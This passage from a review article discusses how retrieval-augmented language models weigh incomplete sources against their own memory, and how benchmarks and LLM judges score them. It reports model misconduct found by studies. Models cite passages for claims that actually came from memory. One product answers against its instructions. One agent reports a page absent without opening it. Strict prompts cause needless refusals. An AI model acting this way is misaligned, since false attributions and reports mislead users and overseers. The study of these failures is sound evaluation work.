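The partly relevant text comes closest to an incomplete source. With a plain prompt, the model lost more than half of the answers it had known, and Knowledgeable-R1 recovered many of them. The gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are especially encouraging because neither dataset was in the training data. But the partly relevant passages mixed useful evidence with distractors, and the study does not report how often a necessary fact was missing, so some of the improvement may come from ignoring distractors rather than filling gaps. Knowledgeable-R1 brought no gain with irrelevant text.

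### What a reward for correct answers teaches

RINSE's objection to training on right and wrong answers also applies to Knowledgeable-R1, because its reward is the same whether the model reads the answer, remembers it or guesses it. Suppose the training data includes the Eiffel Tower question and the page without the opening date. If the model answers "1889", it earns the full reward. It gets practice at using what it knows, but no feedback on whether the page contained the date.

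If the next question is about an obscure tower and comes with a similar page, the model should abstain or search again. But as with Search-R1, "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so guessing can only increase the model's reward.

Training may help a model retrieve facts it already stores, as the title of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) states, so Knowledgeable-R1 may have improved recall and not the weighing of text against memory. One reply is that this doesn't matter if users only need correct answers. An experiment that removed parts of the method also suggests that most of the gain came from learning to keep a remembered answer despite the text. In cases where memory was right and the text false, removing the practice on questions without text lowered accuracy only from 79.6% to 75.8%. Also removing the training that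 carries remembered answers over to prompts with text lowered it to 46.5%.

That skill is not enough if an answer must come from the source, as in Mohammadi's admissions example. A developer would also have to train the model on whether the evidence supports the answer, including examples in which it does not. Teaching a model about omitted exceptions would require training questions whose reference answers depend on those exceptions.

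### Treating another search as a third option

When neither the text nor memory is good enough, a system can look for more evidence. Under Pham and Tran's scoring (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one), a model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.2. If another search has an even chance of settling the question and would otherwise leave the model just as unsure, the expected score after searching is:

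0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The search is worth making if the penalty for it is less than 0.4 points. To decide, the system has to estimate how reliable its current answer is and how likely the search is to help.

*Confidence-Gated RAG for Adaptive Retrieval in Sequential Agents* addresses the first estimate. At each step of a task, the system estimates the risk of failure from the consistency of the model's answers, any contradictions and how heavily later steps depend on the current one. It then retrieves more text, carries out the step or makes a new plan. The test used 20 cloud-computing tasks with hidden constraints, so the agents began with incomplete information.

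The method had the highest score on a rough measure of task completion and searched much less often than an agent that searched at every step. But on a stricter check, agents satisfied the hidden constraints in only 0–2% of cases with keyword search, and some reached 3–7% with search based on meaning. The search tools were a large part of the problem. Even the better one had a recall of only 2% in its first ten results, so better decisions about when to search could have helped very little.

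Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a price for evidence in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*. They divided sources into free, cheap and expensive groups, costing 0, 1 and 4 units per passage. An agent with 20 units to spend per question could buy one passage at a time from any group, or stop and answer.

Two models of similar size used very different amounts of their evidence budget. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B used an average of 0.5 units and scored 49.9 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. Llama 3.1 8B used 13.5 units and scored 46.8, but the difference in score is too small to be meaningful with so few questions. On medical exam questions, raising the budget from 20 to 30 units increased Llama's use from 18.4 to 27.0, while its score went from 60 to 56. Llama seems to have kept acquiring evidence because the budget allowed it, even when it already had enough.

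Qwen's restraint did not help on HotpotQA, where its agent scored 30.3, compared with 40.9 for the best fixed rule for choosing passages. The agent could only repeat searches with the question's original wording, and Wu and colleagues suggest that such multi-step questions require more than that. For the question about the conference, the agent could not search for Estonia's currency after finding Tallinn in the invitation.

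## What counts as good judgment here, and how can it be measured?

If an assistant searches a company's documents, finds no answer and gives a correct one from memory, Joren and colleagues would count this as a success, but Mohammadi would count it as an error. Anyone who tests how models use incomplete sources has to decide first whether to count such answers as successes.

### The dispute over answering from memory

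In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), do Rosario, Younes and Pires take the strict side. They gave three commercial search products the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. They checked the documents, found that 18 did not contain the answer, and kept those questions as "knowledge-gap canaries", which show whether a system answers without support.

A right answer normally earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. On a canary, any answer lost 4 points, even a correct one. Each product answered every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials.

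| Product | Canary trials answered | Correct canary answers | Abstained, all questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 11.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.2% | 97.0% |

The three were almost equally accurate when they answered, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown how differently they handled gaps.

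According to Do Rosario and colleagues, companies buy these products to get answers from their own documents. A product that answers public trivia from memory will probably also answer from memory when asked about contracts or medical records, where its memory contains nothing correct. They did not test private documents, so this is a prediction. They also argue that if answers from memory count, a test measures the underlying model rather than the search product.

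The argument for scoring only truth is that users want correct answers, and 33 of Gemini's 53 canary answers were correct. The strict rule also forbids combining a source with memory, so a model that read the invitation to Tallinn and answered "the euro" would lose 4 points.

Part of this dispute is about how heavily to penalize mistakes. Gemini's canary answers were right 33 times and wrong 20 times. If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, those answers total +13, but if a mistake loses 4, they total −47. With the higher penalty, someone who cared only about truth would also have preferred Gemini to abstain on all the canaries, unless it could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Scoring answers only on whether they were true would have raised Gemini's overall score from 0.793 to about 0.848, but OpenAI's product would still have come first and CustomGPT.ai's last.

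The instructions matter too. The prompts for OpenAI's and Gemini's products included instructions to rely on the documents and a phrase for declining, so Gemini's canary answers went against its instructions. The CustomGPT.ai product was not instructed to decline, yet it abstained most often. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues. With only 18 canaries, the difference between its product and OpenAI's could be chance, but the gap between those two and Gemini is far too large for that.

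### Letting the user choose

*Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models under different user instructions about which source to use. The user can ask the model to answer only from the retrieved text, to use the text first and fall back on its memory, or to use its memory first and fall back on the text when unsure. The researchers combine each instruction with text that agrees with the model's memory, contradicts it or is irrelevant.

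The table applies their scheme to the opening of the Eiffel Tower, for a model that is sure of 1889.

| Instruction | Text gives 1889 | Text gives 1899 | Text is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1889 | 1899 | "I don't know" |
| Text first | 1889 | 1899 | 1889 |
| Memory first | 1889 | 1889 | 1889 |

Repeating the false date is correct under two of the instructions, because the score measures whether the model did what the user asked. *When Context Misleads* (2026) similarly scores a strict mode by agreement with the text and a truth-seeking mode by agreement with the facts.

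Wu and colleagues tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and none satisfied all the needs on even half of the questions. A question counted only if the model answered correctly in all nine combinations, so even a model with an independent 92% chance of being right in each would score 47%.

A strict text-only instruction can also make a model decline to answer when a passage contains the answer. In such cases, the instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 12.1 points. In a sample of questions that models got wrong only under this instruction, 52–98% of the errors were "I don't know", depending on the model and dataset.

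The scheme has no category for a source that states a true rule but omits an exception. Under "text first", a model would follow the library leaflet because it is relevant, and would mislead a reader whose book someone else has reserved. Under "text only", the best reply is that the leaflet allows online renewals but doesn't mention reserved books. An answer that uses both the leaflet and the model's own knowledge, and labels which is which, would serve many readers better.

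### Labelling what came from where

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, ask for answers in which the model supports each statement with either a quotation from a document or a statement from its own knowledge, marked with a confidence score. The model should refuse only if the documents and its own knowledge together are not enough. In their example, a user asks which Olivia Rodrigo album includes the songs "vampire" and "obsessed", but the documents help with only one of the songs. The model can supply the missing information and mark it as its own knowledge.

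They also trained models to answer this way. When the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it, training raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 57.3% with a prompt alone to 75.6%. However, models sometimes reworded a document and labeled the result as their own knowledge. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer only from the documents, the text it labeled as its own knowledge contained the answer 14.3% of the time. Training reduced this to 5.4%.

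Labels can be wrong in the other direction too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, chose a number, often a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory. By this measure, 1.2–15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation. A standard automatic check of whether the passages supported the claims could not distinguish memory-based claims from the others.

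These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the passage's number, the number it had learned in training and an objection to the source, which is more useful than either following the passage or ignoring it.

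Removing the text is another way to check a label. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a line that began "RELIED ON" and named any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They then withheld the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the original answer as dependent on the information if the model gave the answer it suggested at most once, and as not dependent if the model gave that answer at least three times.

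Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on this test, where 0.50 is chance. These tests used a user's suggestion rather than a retrieved page. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it mattered and 23% of those where it did not. Training on labels from the removal test raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 for suggestions, and from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84 for passages that argued for a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers may take "none" as proof that an answer is the model's own, and recommend repeating the removal test when the stakes are high.

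### What common scores miss

Many developers grade retrieval systems by faithfulness. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the text supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose a reader asks the library assistant about renewing a book that someone else has reserved. The answer "You can renew loans online" would mislead the reader, but it scores 100% because the leaflet supports its only claim. The correct answer, "You can renew loans online, but not if another reader has reserved the book", scores 50% because the leaflet supports only one of its two claims.

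Developers intend the score to work this way. In one example, *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a model's warning about a contraindication as fabricated because none of the retrieved documents mention the contraindication. That is reasonable if the model invented it, but a true warning would get the same score. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) still uses faithfulness as its only measure of the answers and takes it to show whether the model is truthful.

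Some tools instead count a claim as faithful if the text doesn't contradict it. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system with no text scored 0.978, while systems with retrieved text scored 0.893–0.902. The study calls the first figure an artifact, since an answer can't contradict a text that isn't there. An incomplete text causes a milder form of this problem because the model has less to contradict.

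*RAG-TESTER* (2026) notes that an answer can be faithful but incomplete if it leaves out important facts. Context recall, the share of a reference answer that the retrieved text covers, can detect gaps in that text. It would expose the leaflet's omission only if whoever wrote the reference answer included the exception. It also measures the search rather than how the model used the results.

Counting overrides doesn't solve the problem either. Two models that each change 20 answers after reading a source have the same override count, even if one corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 2 while the other corrects 2 and introduces 18. Like the memorization ratio, an override count ignores abstentions.

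Abstentions need their own grading category. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) grades refusals as "incomplete", along with vague and partly correct answers, so the resulting score can't distinguish a cautious system from an imprecise one.

### Designing a better test

A test of how a model handles incomplete sources should first establish what the model already knows. One correct answer may be a guess. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but at least three of four independent guesses are right only about 5% of the time. Asking repeatedly helps less if the model makes the same guess every time, so open questions are better than multiple choice.

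The tester should also repeat the closed-book questions in a separate round. Even with no sources in either round, the model will probably miss a few answers it gave earlier. Without this baseline, the tester would attribute ordinary variation to the sources.

Each question then needs several versions of its source. The table shows four versions for the question "Can a reader renew a reserved book online?" The true answer is no for all four.

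| Version | What the leaflet contains | Good answer if memory is allowed | Good answer from the text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | The rule and the exception | No | No |
| Silent | Opening hours and fines | No | The leaflet doesn't cover renewals |
| Exception-free | The rule alone | No | The leaflet allows renewals but doesn't mention reserved books |
| Truncated | The rule and a list of exceptions, cut off before reserved books | No | The list is cut off, so the answer may be missing |

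The complete version is the control that the hearsay study lacked. Comparing the silent and exception-free versions shows whether the model fails to use what it remembers whenever it is given text, or mainly when the text states a definite rule that suggests another answer. The truncated version tests whether the model notices a visible gap. In that version, an agent should also be able to open the rest of the list. All versions should be similar in length and number of passages, so that neither reveals the gap.

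Like ClashEval, the test needs questions where the model should follow the source, such as one about a bus that now leaves at 22:40 when the model would otherwise answer 23:10. It also needs questions that the general rule answers correctly, such as whether a reader can renew a book that nobody has reserved. Otherwise, a model could succeed by assuming an exception every time.

The instruction should specify whether the model may use its memory, and its wording should be the same with and without the text, to avoid the problem that led Canedo to retract a result.

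### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions without any text. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. It is then asked the same questions with incomplete text. For simplicity, the example treats the 60 questions it first got right as known and the other 40 as unknown. The net score is the number right minus the number wrong.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
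|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, closed-book | 60 | 30 | 10 | +30 |
| 60 known, incomplete text | 42 | 12 | 6 | +30 |
| 40 unknown, incomplete text | 4 | 20 | 16 | −16 |
| All 100, incomplete text | 46 | 32 | 22 | +14 |

The model lost 18 of its 60 known answers (30%), getting 12 wrong (20%) and abstaining on 6 (10%). The Parametric Suppression Rate measures this kind of loss, but a designer also needs separate counts of errors and abstentions. Reducing errors requires keeping the text from misleading the model, while reducing abstentions requires getting the model to use what it learned in training.

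The total number of wrong answers rose only from 30 to 32, which understates the harm the text did. The model made 12 new errors on questions it had known, while its errors on the other 40 questions fell from 30 to 20 because the text helped it find 4 correct answers and abstain more often.

The choice of standard changes the result again. If each mistake loses 4 points, the model scores −60 without the text and −82 with it, so always abstaining would be better than either. If the user wants answers only from the text and none of the texts contains an answer, the 46 right answers are violations too, and only the 22 abstentions are good responses.

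Repeating the closed-book round shows how much of the loss to attribute to the text. If the model still answers 57 of the 60 known questions correctly, ordinary variation could account for about 3 of the 18 lost answers. With only 60 known questions, a measured loss of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 43%, so comparing two similar models would take several hundred questions.

*When Context Misleads* offers a way to compare remedies by their parametric recovery rate, the share of the gap between closed-book accuracy and accuracy with ordinary retrieval that a method closes. In the example, the gap is 14 right answers, so a method that got 53 right would recover half of it. A method could also close the gap by ignoring the sources, so the test needs questions on which the model should trust the source over what it already knows.

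### Can a language model grade the answers?

Testers often use a language model to grade answers, especially long ones. The judge's own memory can interfere with its grading, just as the tested model's memory can interfere with its answers.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade answers by the reference provided. The models were supposed to pass answers that matched the new reference and fail those that matched the original. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, no better than chance. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any set.

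Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The drop almost vanished when the new reference matched the judge's own answer. This suggests the judges could do the task but relied on memory when it conflicted with the reference.

In a test of incomplete sources, this bias would matter most on questions where the source should override memory. If the judge has also memorized the 23:10 bus, it may mark the correct answer, 22:40, as wrong. Real updates would probably cause fewer errors than random swaps, since GPT-4o dropped only 22.0 points on SciQ when the false reference was plausible, and fast-changing facts caused fewer problems than stable ones. For short answers, a program can avoid the bias by checking each answer against a list of accepted forms,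 though it will miss some unexpected wordings.

Judges also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied clinical notes that software writes from conversations between doctors and patients. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

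Eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one 79–94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when content had been omitted. Ties counted as half, and chance is 50%. Neither rewording the prompt nor combining eight votes produced a usable detector. These judges ran with reasoning turned off, but two of the versions showed the same pattern with a judge from the Gemini family, which did not allow reasoning to be turned off.

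Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One system that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that combined both steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both approaches still missed most of the notes with omissions.

A tester who has removed a known exception can skip the listing step. The judge then only has to decide whether the answer states that readers can't renew reserved books, rather than whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that this narrower question will work better, but the tester should still check a sample by hand.

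### Did the agent look in the right places?

A correct answer may not be enough to show that a search agent used good judgment. If a manager asks whether anyone wrote a report after an outage, an agent could answer "no" without searching and happen to be right. As with any argument from silence, the answer is well supported only if the agent looked where the report would have been.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) includes a "Silence" track that tests whether an agent looked for evidence in the right places. A program searches a company's event log for events that should have led to another, such as an outage that should have led to a report. A configuration file lists the places where evidence of the second event would appear, and the program compares that list with a record of the agent's searches and the documents it opened. The search counts for 70% of the score and the final answer for 30%.

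In one case, the agent DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on a certain date in Confluence, a tool for shared company documents. The page existed and was one of eleven items on the list, but the agent never opened it and reported that there was no such page. Two language models that read only the question and the agent's reply scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273, for a combined score of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

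This case shows that a judge can't verify a search from the agent's description of it. But anyone with the correct answer could have marked this reply wrong without checking the search. The check matters more when the agent correctly reports that something is absent but hasn't looked properly.

On all 39 Silence questions, the agent's answers scored an average of 0.359 with its search tools and 0.487 when it saw only the question. Flynt describes the second figure as close to chance, since some of the events had happened and others had not. Searching therefore did not visibly help, although 39 questions are too few to show that it did harm.

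Because of how the score is weighted, an agent that searches everywhere and then gives the wrong answer can score 0.70, while one that guesses correctly without searching scores 0.30. It is safer to read the scores for searching and answering separately, and GroundEval reports both. The tests also used a simulated company with a complete event log. In a real company, a person has to review the list of places to search, and an agent can get full marks without searching a place the list omits.
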